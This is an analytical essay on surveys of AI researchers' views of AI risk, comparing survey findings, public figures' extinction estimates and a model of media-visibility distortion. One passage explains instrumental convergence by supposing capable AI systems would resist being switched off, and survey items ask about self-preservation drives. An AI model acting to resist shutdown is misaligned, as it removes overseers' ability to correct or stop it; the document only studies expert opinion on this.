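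The talk had much less effect than the choice to attend. The talk raised the mean estimate by about 6 points, and people who had known little about the subject changed their estimates most. None of the ten who called themselves experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

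## Surveys that asked about worries and concepts instead of odds

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers an open question of a kind missing from the AI Impacts surveys: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Existential risk came up in 3.4% of the answers. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) concludes that researchers mostly regard AI as a "normal technology" and worry about what people will do with it.

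### Whom the UCL team asked and what they answered

The team found its respondents through arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before a journal accepts them. It used papers from January 2020 to February 2024 in four categories: artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision and language. These papers had 165,226 authors, and the team emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random. It offered no payment, and the survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024.

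The paper's 7.6% response rate counts everyone who started the survey. Of those, 5,318 people finished it, and the team analysed the answers of 4,260, or 4.3% of those invited. Grace and colleagues got a 15% response rate when they offered $50.

This sampling frame is broader than the one Grace and colleagues used. It includes scientists in other fields who use AI tools, and social scientists who study AI. Very few respondents could have been AI safety researchers. Even if all of the roughly 600 technical people in the 2025 headcount were among the 165,226 authors, only about 15 of the 4,260 respondents would have come from that group at the average response rate. The 3.4% therefore describes AI researchers in general and can't be used to estimate the views of safety researchers.

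The team sorted 3,718 answers to the open question by hand. These are the eight most common worries, followed by five that could involve losing control of AI:

| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use, by criminals or others who mean harm | 10.6% |
| Misuse, meaning incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| The public misunderstanding AI | 5.4% |
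| General effects on society | 5.2% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI, such as superintelligence | 2.0% |
| Safety, without further detail | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

About 126 people gave an answer that the team counted as existential risk, such as "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction". But the team put a fear of the "eventual disempowerment of humans" in a different category, although the 2023 survey's main question treated permanent disempowerment and extinction as one outcome. Combining the last five rows of the table gives a share between 4% and 12%, which can't be narrowed because the team could put one answer into as many as three categories. Some answers in these rows were also about milder problems, such as relying on AI for important decisions without knowing whether it is aligned with our interests.

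The 3.4% depends partly on how the team defined its categories, but even on the broadest count, at least 88% of the answers were about something else.

In the survey, which didn't define AGI, 51% of respondents agreed that it was inevitable. They were more likely than other respondents to worry about existential risk (5% versus 1%), but also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, so expecting very powerful AI doesn't reliably make researchers more cautious.

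### How researchers compared with the public

O'Donovan and colleagues had expected AI researchers to have very different views from the public. They borrowed some questions from a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey of the British public, and found that the two groups differed widely on benefits but much less on harms.

Eighty-seven percent of the researchers thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks, compared with 57% of the public. Fewer than 1% of researchers thought AI couldn't have a positive impact on people's lives, while 36% of the public thought so. But both groups chose the same top three from a list of possible harms: disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, and the researchers' was less contact between people.

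The comparison is approximate because the researchers lived in 92 countries and answered a year later. The team found that researchers in Britain didn't differ much from the others on the main issues.

### How 3% and 5% fit together

The 3.4% is the share of people whose main worry was existential risk, while the 5% median from the 2023 AI Impacts survey is a typical estimate of the probability of extinction. The two figures therefore don't contradict each other, though they can seem to, because people who take a 5% chance of extinction seriously ought to mention it when asked about their worries.

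A researcher might put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10%, twice the 2023 median, and the chance that it will fill elections with false information at 95%. If asked to name one worry, this researcher may well still say misinformation, because it is nearly certain and has already begun.

The 2023 respondents seem to have thought in much this way, since many of them were seriously concerned about false information. The Decoder reports that they also worried about mass manipulation and authoritarian control of populations. Their answers are better evidence than a comparison with UCL's respondents, because the same people gave the 5% median.

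We can estimate how often a substantial probability of extinction becomes a person's main worry. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of researchers put the risk at 10% or more, depending on the wording. Suppose UCL's respondents had similar beliefs, and everyone who named existential risk was in that group. Then between

3.4 ÷ 51 ≈ 7% and 3.4 ÷ 41 ≈ 8%

of the people who put the risk at 10% or more named it as their main worry. With the broadest count of 12%, it would be between 24% and 29%. Most people with a fairly high estimate would still have named something else.

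The two results still conflict somewhat. Someone who ranked worries by expected deaths would put extinction first even if they gave it only a 1% chance. So either most researchers don't rank their worries this way, or many of them don't believe the number they gave. Both are probably partly true. People often worry most about problems they can see, and answers to the 2023 survey changed with the wording of the questions, which suggests that many respondents had no settled estimate.

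The UCL survey asked researchers to name one concern. The result is good evidence that existential risk isn't foremost in most AI researchers' minds, but poor evidence that they dismiss it, because someone can be concerned about several things. The team's own article, Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, therefore goes too far when it answers the question in its title with "Our survey suggests not". The answers also can't be used to work out a p(doom), because a person who named extinction might have put its probability at only 1%.

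The 5% median has the opposite limitation. It shows that at least half of the respondents put the risk at 5% or more, which most people would consider high for the end of humanity, but it doesn't show whether they think about the risk much or want policy to focus on it.

The UCL team doesn't think researchers' predictions are worth much. Responsible AI UK reports that researchers' views are valuable because they show how people close to the technology see its risks now. That is a reasonable purpose for a survey, but asking about probability can still help show what people believe.

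### The argument about powerful voices

O'Donovan and colleagues argue that a few powerful people dominate the public debate about AI and fill it with extreme promises and threats, so the public hears little of what most researchers think. According to Tech Brew (2025), the team described some of these people as leaders of AI companies and others as "evangelists for the technology" or "self-proclaimed 'experts.'"

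The survey supports the claim that researchers have a wide range of worries, since no category got more than 11% of the answers. It doesn't show how far the public debate departs from that range, because the team didn't measure how much attention the news media give to each worry or question the people it considers too prominent. Some of them might have named misinformation too. Public figures often talk about extinction because interviewers ask about it, just as Grace and colleagues asked their respondents.

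The paper also argues that "distance lends enchantment", meaning that people who work directly with a technology are less sure about it than people one step removed. The survey is weak evidence for this because the team tested whether people's worries varied with five traits, including gender, type of employer and belief in AGI, but did not test whether they varied with how much people's jobs involved AI. The variety of worries among thousands of people also doesn't show that they were unsure, since each person may be quite certain of their own.

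### Two outlooks among 111 experts

Field was also dissatisfied with surveys that asked only for forecasts and wanted to know what made some experts more worried than others. He emailed his survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and got 111 responses. Most of the safety researchers came from ERA, a Cambridge fellowship programme he was taking part in.

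Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. These are the results for six of the statements:

| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
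| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

People are most likely to quote the first result, which the paper's abstract rounds to 78%, but the statement is mild. Someone could agree that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and still think the public hears too much about them. Since 77% agreed with the first statement and 43% with the second, at least 20% must have agreed with both if the same people rated them.

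The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh (1.57 is 11/7, for example), so they probably come from just seven people and are only suggestive. Safety researchers were only slightly more likely than the others to expect AI to develop a drive for self-preservation, but they disagreed much more strongly with the idea that people could always turn it off.

Field concludes that experts fall into two clusters, those who see AI as a "controllable tool" and those who see it as an "uncontrollable agent". People who thought future AIs would have no goals of their own also tended to think that humans could turn them off and that catastrophic risks were overstated. People who expected AIs to have self-preservation drives tended to think researchers should be concerned. The "controllable tool" group preferred AGI sooner, while most of the safety researchers wanted it "eventually,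 but not soon". Similarly, most alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey supported a pause or dramatic slowdown.

Field's analysis shows that certain beliefs go together, but not that experts form two camps. He linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, and a correlation of 0.25 means that one belief accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. If half of the experts had strongly agreed that AIs would be tools and half had strongly disagreed, the standard deviation of their answers would have been 2. It was 1.07, so many experts must have given answers in between. Bristow and colleagues' objection to dividing people into "ethics" and "alignment" camps applies here too.

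### Who had heard of instrumental convergence

Field also asked how well people knew four AI safety concepts. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate aims. For example, a system that books flights and one that designs medicines would both fail at their tasks if someone switched them off. If they were capable enough to realise this, both would have a reason to resist, even if nobody had given them a desire to survive.

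In the paper's detailed results, 21% of the experts knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, 16% knew a little about it, and 63% had either heard only the name or never heard of it. The abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it. The actual share was at least 37% and probably higher.

Of the experts, 47% knew the alignment problem well or fairly well, and 23% knew scalable oversight that well. Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

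Experts can also have considered an idea without knowing the term for it. About half expected self-preservation drives to emerge, one of the main predictions of instrumental convergence. Since only 37% knew even a little about that concept, at least one in seven must have expected such drives without knowing much about the theory. Gaps in vocabulary weren't limited to safety, since 43% of the same experts had never heard of empirical risk minimisation, a standard idea in machine learning theory, or knew only the name.

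### Does unfamiliarity cause low concern?

Field found that experts who knew less about safety concepts worried less, and suggested that scepticism "may stem more from unfamiliarity" than from disagreement with the arguments. Among those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% thought we could always turn off AI, compared with 41% of the others. Experts more familiar with instrumental convergence also tended to agree less that catastrophic risks were overstated (a correlation of −0.23).

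*The Economics of p(doom)* later cited Field as showing that disagreement about p(doom) "follows partly" from how much experts have been exposed to safety arguments. That treats the correlation as a cause, and Field measured agreement with statements rather than p(doom).

Causation could run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about AI safety. An AI researcher who thinks extinction is absurd may never read a paper on instrumental convergence. If so, teaching sceptics the term would not change their opinion.

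The safety researchers in the sample are another problem. They know these terms because of their job, and they worry more than most. Even if familiarity made no difference to anyone else, including them would produce a correlation of

*p*(1 − *p*) × *a* × *b* ÷ (*s* × *t*)

Here *p* is the share of the sample who are safety researchers. *a* is the difference between their average familiarity and everyone else's, and *b* is the difference in how much the two groups agree that risks are overstated. *s* and *t* are the standard deviations of the two measures.

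The percentages Field gives for people's occupations fit a total of 86 people, so *p* is about 7 ÷ 86. The other published figures give *b* ≈ −1.7 and *t* = 1.19. For familiarity, suppose that safety researchers averaged 3.5 on his scale from 0 to 4 and everyone else averaged 1.1, with a standard deviation of 1.3. The correlation would then be

0.075 × 2.4 × (−1.7) ÷ (1.3 × 1.19) ≈ −0.20

which is almost as strong as the one Field found. The familiarity figures are guesses, but they show that seven people could account for most of the result. A correlation calculated only among academics would be much better evidence.

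Selection could also strengthen the link. If sceptics who know the safety arguments tend to refuse such surveys, as Thomas Dietterich did, the sceptics who respond will mostly be people who have never thought about the subject. Field acknowledges that people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond.

He did directly test whether exposure changes people's minds. Each respondent read one of four short texts, assigned at random, and then rated the statements again. Three were warnings about advanced technology, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a Wired article on AI that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. People became slightly more worried on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the warnings had much the same effect as the Wired article.

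This result counts against the idea that a little information would make sceptics worry, but the test was weak. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 for each text, and they had read for less than five minutes. Longer exposure may have more effect. Estimates rose somewhat after Nate Soares's talk at Harvard, although everyone there had chosen to attend and there was no comparison group.

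Exposure to the arguments probably has some effect on how much people worry, but Field's survey can't show how large it is, and the correlation doesn't justify dismissing sceptics as uninformed. His respondents' comments also suggest real disagreement. When asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one named the belief that AI will eventually destroy humans, and another named the belief that such a catastrophe is impossible.

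### Twenty-five interviews about automated AI research

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI builds better AI, which builds better AI still, until it no longer needs human help. Twenty of the researchers considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

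The most common reason, raised in 18 interviews, was that automated research would make every other danger from AI worse. Participants in 17 interviews feared that AI would advance faster than people and institutions could understand or control it. Six participants worried that the first company or country to automate its research would gain too much power.

The researchers invited 182 people and found the 25 participants in three ways:

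- Seven had written papers that turned up in searches for terms such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion".
- Eight came from conference workshops on related subjects, such as AI agents for science and models that improve themselves.
- Ten came through personal contacts and recommendations from other participants, including contacts from the MATS training programme.

These are good ways to find people who have thought about automated AI research, but the result can't show that 80% of AI researchers share their concern, or what most of the people invited think. The share of all those invited who agree could be anywhere from 11%, if none of the 157 who didn't take part agreed with the 20, to 97%, if all of them did. The researchers did look for critics, and asked participants to recommend people who disagreed with them. One of the PhD students they interviewed doubted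 that most AI researchers even think about the problem.

The subject of the interviews also matters, because participants spent 40 to 60 minutes discussing automated AI research and whether it was dangerous. In the UCL survey, where people could name anything, too few mentioned automated AI research for it to get its own category. The dates may explain part of the difference, since AI became much better at writing code in the year between the two studies.

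*What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026), an article for a wider audience, states the result more broadly, saying that "researchers at top AI companies" are more worried about automating their own job than any other. Only seven participants worked at such companies, though another four used to. The paper lists most of them simply as research scientists, so it isn't clear how many worked on safety.

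The interviews are more useful for understanding why people disagree. Interviewees at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research through gradual improvements, while academics more often expected major obstacles, such as getting AI to produce original ideas. The people closest to the most advanced systems were more confident that the technology would transform research, contrary to the idea that "distance lends enchantment."

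Participants had several explanations for the difference. One researcher who had left a leading company thought that people inside the companies had watched AI improve and seen earlier objections turn out to be false. Others pointed out that believers in fast progress choose to join these companies, and sceptics added that the companies have to impress investors. These explanations could all be true, and Field and colleagues had too few participants to separate their effects.

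Academics may also be less willing to discuss the idea. One PhD student feared that anyone who raised it would be "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", although people talk about it freely in Silicon Valley. A company researcher said colleagues could discuss it openly at work, with encouragement from senior staff, while academics worried about losing funding. If they are right, university AI researchers hear less concern from their colleagues than those colleagues feel. Universities and research organisations employed 77% of the UCL respondents, and academics made up about two thirds of Field's earlier sample. Both surveys therefore mostly describe the group that these participants thought was more reluctant to talk.

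## Where well-known figures fall in the measured distributions

Most of the well-known people who have given a numerical estimate of the risk from AI put it at or below 25%, the median among the AI safety leaders surveyed in February 2026. A few took positions more extreme than anyone in that survey, some higher and some lower. The comparison is rough because these people were rarely answering the same question as the leaders, and most of them don't work in AI safety.

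### What they have said

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, published the week Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, collected several well-known estimates, including those of Roman Yampolskiy, Elon Musk and Yann LeCun. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) quotes Dario Amodei and Yoshua Bengio and summarises the argument of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book. Neel Nanda gave his estimate in a video for the nonprofit Palisade Research, cited in a Reuters story that The Jerusalem Post ran as *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Geoffrey Hinton gave his latest figure to the Guardian, and the Chinese report *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (凤凰网, 2026) repeats it.

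| Person | Works in AI safety | Estimate | Outcome | Time span or condition | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | Yes | 99.99% | Existential catastrophe | None given | By September 2026 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky (with Nate Soares) | Yes | No number | Human extinction | If anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's | 2025 |
| Elon Musk | No | About 20% | "Doom", not defined | None given | By September 2026 |
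| Yoshua Bengio | Not in 2023 | 20% | "Catastrophic" | None given | 2023 |
| Dario Amodei | No | 10–25% | Something goes "catastrophically wrong" for civilisation | None given | By 2025 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | No | 10–20% | Human extinction | Coming decades | October 2026 |
| Neel Nanda | Yes | At least 10% | Human extinction | None given | September 2026 |
| Yann LeCun | No | "A lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | "Doom", not defined | None given | By September 2026 |

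Bengio mostly did general AI research when he gave his figure, and he has since founded LawZero, a safety nonprofit. In May 2026 he warned that humanity risked extinction within ten years, according to *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

Sources disagree even about the most extreme estimates. Field gives Yampolskiy's estimate as 99% rather than 99.99%, which raises humanity's implied chance of survival from 0.01% to 1%. Field describes LeCun's estimate as effectively zero.

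### Hinton's number

Hinton's "10% to 20%" has appeared with at least four meanings:

- extinction within 30 years, in a BBC radio interview covered by Madhyamam's *AI could pose an existential threat*
- AI taking over, in an interview quoted by Fortune
- extinction after someone develops superintelligence, in another article by Fortune
- extinction in the coming decades, in the Guardian.

These should have different probabilities. If a takeover and extinction are equally likely, nearly every takeover must end with everyone dead. If the risk is the same with and without the condition that superintelligence exists, superintelligence must be nearly certain. Hinton probably doesn't hold all of these views precisely. He called the takeover figure a "wild guess". In Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he put the risk of catastrophic harm within 20 years at 20% and said such numbers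 were "just gut feelings".

His number has also stayed much the same while his time span has shrunk. On the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September 2026 he called 10% a reasonable estimate and 1% a silly one. He used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now thinks it may be ten years or less, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026). A 15% risk spread over 30 years is about half a point a year, while the same risk spread over ten years is three times that. (The report also credits Coxon with the estimate of more than 10% within a decade, which was Evan Hubinger's, so the less famous man's number went to the more famous one.)

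Later that month Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, called such predictions "hurtful" and complained that Hinton's number wasn't based on science or research (Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*). Hinton answered that he wasn't predicting anything. He said the number was there to show that the risk is serious, since nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of rolling over.

If so, it may be a poor guide to what Hinton privately believes. *The Economics of p(doom)* gives his estimate as about 50%. Among the safety leaders, 10% is in the bottom quarter of answers and 50% is at the edge of the top quarter, so he can look unusually calm or unusually worried depending on which quotation you use.

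### Which comparisons work

The leaders' estimates of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 ranged from 5% to 95%. The middle half fell between 14% and 50%.

Yampolskiy's 99.99% is higher than any of them, and higher than 98%, the highest answer to the second question in Rob Bensinger's 2021 survey. He gave no end date, so his estimate for this century could be somewhat lower, but it would have to be much lower to be typical. If "effectively zero" fairly describes LeCun's position, it is below the leaders' lowest answer.

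Only the top of Amodei's range reaches the leaders' median. The outcome he describes is also broader than theirs, since it includes civilisation going badly wrong and later recovering. Leaving aside dangers other than AI, his answer to their question should therefore be the same or lower, so the difference in wording can't explain why he seems less worried. However, he may have become more worried since 2025.

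Hinton's extinction figure is a worse match for the leaders' question. It leaves out disempowerment and risks that don't involve AI, and the "coming decades" it covers probably end before 2100. All three differences make it lower than his answer to the leaders' question would be. His estimate for AI taking over is a better match, and it too is below the leaders' median.

Nanda's "at least 10%" can't be placed because it is compatible with nearly every answer the leaders gave. Musk's and Bengio's 20% would fall just below the median, but neither statement defines the outcome well enough to say more.

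Yudkowsky and Soares make a conditional claim. Someone could be 95% sure that superintelligence built with today's methods would kill everyone, and think there is a 60% chance that anyone builds it that way before 2100. That person's overall estimate from this route would be 57% (0.95 × 0.60), within the range of the leaders' top quarter. Someone with the same view of the technology but more faith in an international ban would have a lower estimate.

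Among AI researchers in general, however, nearly half of those surveyed in 2023 put the risk at 10% or more, so the lower end of Hinton's range is a common view in his own profession. Many also share LeCun's view that the risk is low, since half answered 5% or less.

Where these figures fall also depends on which safety survey is used. The median in the 2020 survey was 10%, and everyone in the table who gave a number is at or above that.

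### A measure of distortion

To say how far fame distorts the picture of a group, we need each member's belief and visibility weight, which is that person's share of the total attention paid to the group. Write *x*ᵢ for the belief of person *i*, *w*ᵢ for the weight, and *n* for the number of people. The weights add up to 1. An outsider who averages everything they hear gets the visibility-weighted mean, and the distortion *D* is the difference between that and the plain mean *x̄*:

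*D* = Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ − *x̄*

This is closely related to the covariance of weight and belief, which measures whether they rise and fall together. The covariance is the average of *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ minus the average weight times the average belief. Because the weights add up to 1, the average weight is 1/*n*, so

cov(*w*, *x*) = (1/*n*) Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ − (1/*n*) *x̄* = *D*/*n*

and therefore

*D* = *n* × cov(*w*, *x*)

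If fame is unrelated to belief, their covariance is zero and the mean is correct, even if one person gets almost all the attention.

In an invented group of five researchers, the estimates of the risk are 5%, 25%, 35%, 45% and 65%. The plain mean is 35%. "Spread" here means the standard deviation of the estimates an outsider hears.

| Who gets the attention | Attention to each person, in the same order | Mean heard | Distortion | Spread |
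|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally | 20%, 20%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 35% | 0 | 20 points |
| Mostly the most worried | 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 60% | 53% | +18 points | 17 points |
| Mostly the least worried | 60%, 20%, 10%, 5%, 5% | 17% | −18 points | 17 points |
| Both extremes | 45%, 3%, 4%, 3%, 45% | 35% | 0 | 29 points |
| Mostly the person in the middle | 5%, 5%, 80%, 5%, 5% | 35% | 0 | 10 points |

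In the second row, the weights differ from their average of 20% by −15, −15, −10, 0 and +40 points, and the beliefs differ from their own average by −30, −10, 0, +10 and +30 points. Multiplying each pair of differences and averaging the products gives a covariance of 3.6 points, and five times that is 18 points.

The last two rows both have a distortion of zero, but one makes the group look like two hostile camps and the other makes it look nearly unanimous. So outsiders can be right about the group's mean view and still be wrong about how divided it is.

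If we take the middle of each range, count Nanda as 10% and LeCun as zero, and suppose that Yudkowsky would say 95%, the eight well-known figures' estimates have a mean of about 35%, almost the same as the leaders' 34%, though the eight estimates are for different outcomes. But six of the eight are at 20% or below and the other two are at 95% or above, while about half of the leaders' answers are between 20% and 95%.

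The formula covers only members of the group, while most of the people in the table aren't AI safety researchers. If outsiders treat them as if they were, there is a further error. Suppose that a share *v* of the attention goes to such people and that their mean belief is *y*. The total error is then

(1 − *v*) × *D* + *v* × (*y* − *x̄*)

For instance, if 60% of the attention went to company heads and professors whose mean was 15%, and the field's mean was 34%, an outsider's estimate of the field's mean would be about 11 points too low even if *D* were zero (0.6 × (34 − 15) ≈ 11).

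### How to measure visibility

The simplest measure of a person's prominence is the number of news articles that mention them. This count gives a local paper the same weight as a television network, and it includes passing mentions. Weighting by audience size would fix the first problem, though view counts on social media are unreliable. Citations in research papers measure attention from other researchers, so they are suited to studying how the field sees itself but not what the public hears.

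Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* counted how often major news outlets had mentioned the 150 most cited AI academics in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States, up to September 2019. It found no significant relation between citations and mentions. The ten most mentioned people in each country had 77% of the mentions in Britain and 70% in the United States, while more than half of the academics in each country had none. One reason is that reporters go back to people who give usable quotes quickly, and some reuse quotes from other outlets.

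When attention is this concentrated, even a slight link between fame and belief can distort the mean a good deal. The formula can also be written as

*D* = *r* × *c* × *s*

where *r* is the correlation between weight and belief, *c* is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their average, and *s* is the standard deviation of the beliefs. The British figures imply that *c* is at least 2.8. If attention to safety researchers were as uneven, and their beliefs had a standard deviation of 25 points, a correlation of only 0.1 would produce a distortion of 0.1 × 2.8 × 25 = 7 points.

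### The climate study

The best-known attempt to compare visibility with expertise is *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists and contrarians* (Petersen, Vincent and Westerling, 2019). It compares 386 people who publicly dispute the scientific consensus on climate change with 386 climate scientists. The researchers drew the contrarians from Heartland Institute conference speakers, a sceptical report's lead authors, and profiles on DeSmog, a website that tracks climate disinformation. The scientists were the most cited authors in about 200,000 research papers. The researchers searched for all 772 names in about 100,000 media articles published before the end of 2016.

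| People and outlets compared | Articles naming contrarians | Articles naming scientists | Contrarians' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 772 people, all outlets | 26,072 | 17,530 | 60% |
| All 772 people, 30 mainstream outlets | 2,482 | 2,463 | 50% |
| Only people with published research, all outlets | 16,670 | 15,896 | 51% |
| Only people with published research, 30 mainstream outlets | 1,619 | 2,235 | 42% |

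The headline result, that contrarians got 49% more coverage, comes from the first row. In the last row, scientists got 38% more. (The paper gives the difference in the third row as 1%, but the counts differ by about 5%.) A few people got much of the coverage in both groups. Contrarians appeared in a mean of 104 articles and a median of 22.5, and scientists in a mean of 57.5 and a median of 5.

Half of the people in each comparison were contrarians by design, so an even split would give contrarians 50% of the coverage. The distortion ranges from +10 points in the first row to −8 in the last. But only a few per cent of climate scientists reject the consensus, so contrarians were over-represented in every row relative to their share of the field. The figures overstate this over-representation because the study didn't count coverage of the thousands of less cited scientists.

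The climate scientist Judith Curry, whom the study listed as a contrarian, called it the worst paper she had seen in a reputable journal. Curry (2019) pointed out in *The latest travesty in 'consensus enforcement'* that the contrarians included politicians and journalists, whose natural counterparts would be people like Al Gore and Greta Thunberg. She also objected to relying on DeSmog, which she considers partisan, and to treating citations as a measure of expertise. One of the listed contrarians, Scott Denning, supports the consensus and had spoken in favor of it at a Heartland conference.

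A commenter on her post added that people chosen partly because blogs discuss them will naturally get more coverage in blogs. Petersen, Vincent and Westerling (2020), in *Addendum*, accept that showing only that the contrarians were more visible would be "tautological". They say their result is the comparison of media visibility with scientific standing. They also report that eight people who qualified for both groups stayed in the contrarian group. They name the different make-up of the groups as the study's main limitation.

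These are good criticisms of the 49% figure. They are much weaker against the finding that coverage is very uneven within each group, because that finding doesn't depend on who belongs in which group. In *Nature Communications Creates a Scientist Blacklist*, Wood objected to the list of names itself, accusing the researchers of trying to censor the people on it.

A similar study of AI risk would also have to decide whom to include. Leaving out Musk because he isn't a researcher could change the result as much as leaving out politicians changed the result of the climate study.

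### Counts of who speaks about AI

Nobody seems to have published such a count for AI risk in 2025 or 2026. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) analysed more than 12,000 articles about harms from AI in six countries, but sorted them by type of risk and by outlet, not by the people in them.

The closest available count of media coverage, by the media-monitoring company Carma, covers AI news in general. *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, based on 12,000 articles from 2025, reports that Sam Altman had 33% of the coverage of AI leaders, Elon Musk 27%, Jensen Huang 13% and Dario Amodei 4%. None of them does AI safety research as their main job.

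In *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?*, Lüders, Promies and colleagues got very different results from 905 German newspaper articles published between November 2022 and April 2024. They recorded 1,247 instances of someone being quoted about language models. Musk accounted for 2.65% of them and Altman for 2.57%, while business people and scientists each accounted for about 30%. Musk's share is ten times as large in Carma's count, mainly because Carma compared him only with other AI leaders. A visibility weight is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whose attention it measures and which group the person is compared with.

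### Which way does fame distort the picture?

One reason to think visible figures are more extreme than the field is that Yampolskiy and LeCun fall outside the leaders' range, on opposite sides. Another is that news organisations have an incentive to favour alarming guests. Ryan Heath, a former Axios journalist, said in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* that it "in no way surprises me that the negative scenario gets more clicks". Carma found that the news media overstated how anxious people were about AI in more than half of the countries it studied.

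A few people can also supply much of what the public reads about long-term risk. In Sweden, *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) examined 74 opinion articles about AI. Computer scientists were the largest group of academic authors, but none wrote about long-term risk. Mathematicians, economists and philosophers wrote most of the articles on that subject, and all four articles by mathematicians came from one person.

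The argument that the field is more worried than its public image suggests depends on who gets the most attention. In a study of the New York Times's AI coverage, Tech Policy Press found that 67% of the people quoted worked in the commercial technology industry. In Carma's count, Altman, Musk and Huang together received 73% of the coverage. Of these three, only Musk appears in the table above, and his figure is below the leaders' median. Huang thinks people should stop making such predictions.

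Even very worried people have a reason to cite a low probability, because 10% is enough to make their argument. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose staff gave a mean estimate of 80% in Bensinger's survey. They write that AI companies are not on track to solve alignment, yet they ask how governments should respond "even if" the chance of extinction is only 10%. Nanda and Hubinger gave minimums, which people can easily repeat as if they were estimates.

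The second case seems somewhat stronger for people who follow AI mainly through the news, because company heads get much of the coverage. But it depends heavily on the February survey, and would largely disappear if the typical safety researcher still put the risk at 10%, as in 2020. Someone who learned about AI safety from Yudkowsky and Soares's book would probably make the opposite error.

Both groups would hear little from people with estimates in between. At least 21 of the 59 leaders put the risk at 25% or more but below 70%. Of the well-known figures who gave a number, only Amodei reaches that range, and only with the top of his estimate. Geoffrey Irving, who puts the risk of extinction at about 50%, is much less famous. An outsider could easily conclude that people who worry about AI think the chance of disaster is either about one in ten or close to certain.

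## How to survey the field so that the result can be trusted

A survey would have to sample from a list of the whole field, and get answers from most of those sampled, to show how many safety researchers hold the middle estimates that the public seldom hears. The 2020 survey got replies from 56% of the people invited, but its list covered only some organisations. The field is small enough to make a much better survey affordable. It would need about 300 answers, which at $150 each would cost $45,000, less than half of what AI Impacts pays its respondents.

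### Building the list

The organisers could combine four kinds of record: staff lists, safety papers, records of grants for safety work, and lists of research fellowship alumni. Staff lists miss many academics, and papers miss company researchers who don't publish. Grant records miss company employees altogether. Alumni lists include people who don't yet have a job title, but also many who have since left the field.

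Next comes a rule for who counts, which the organisers should publish before they see any answers. Otherwise they could pick, even without meaning to, the definition that gives the result they expect. A reasonable rule has two levels:

- Under the narrow definition, a person has spent at least half of their working time over the past year on technical or governance research meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI.
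- The broad definition adds people who spend at least a fifth of their time on such research, current fellows, grantmakers, and staff of advocacy groups.

A screening question at the start would sort respondents into the two groups, and the organisers would report every result for both. If the median is 25% under one definition and 15% under the other, readers should know that before they argue about which is right.

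AE Studio's 2024 survey had no such list, since anyone "associated with alignment" could take it. An open link can badly skew the sample. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* used answers from a 2021 survey by AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped people enter the field. The analysis originally described the respondents as people the organisation had already worked with, but someone who had worked on the survey commented that, based on the timing of the responses, they estimated half came from the audience of one YouTuber, Rob Miles.

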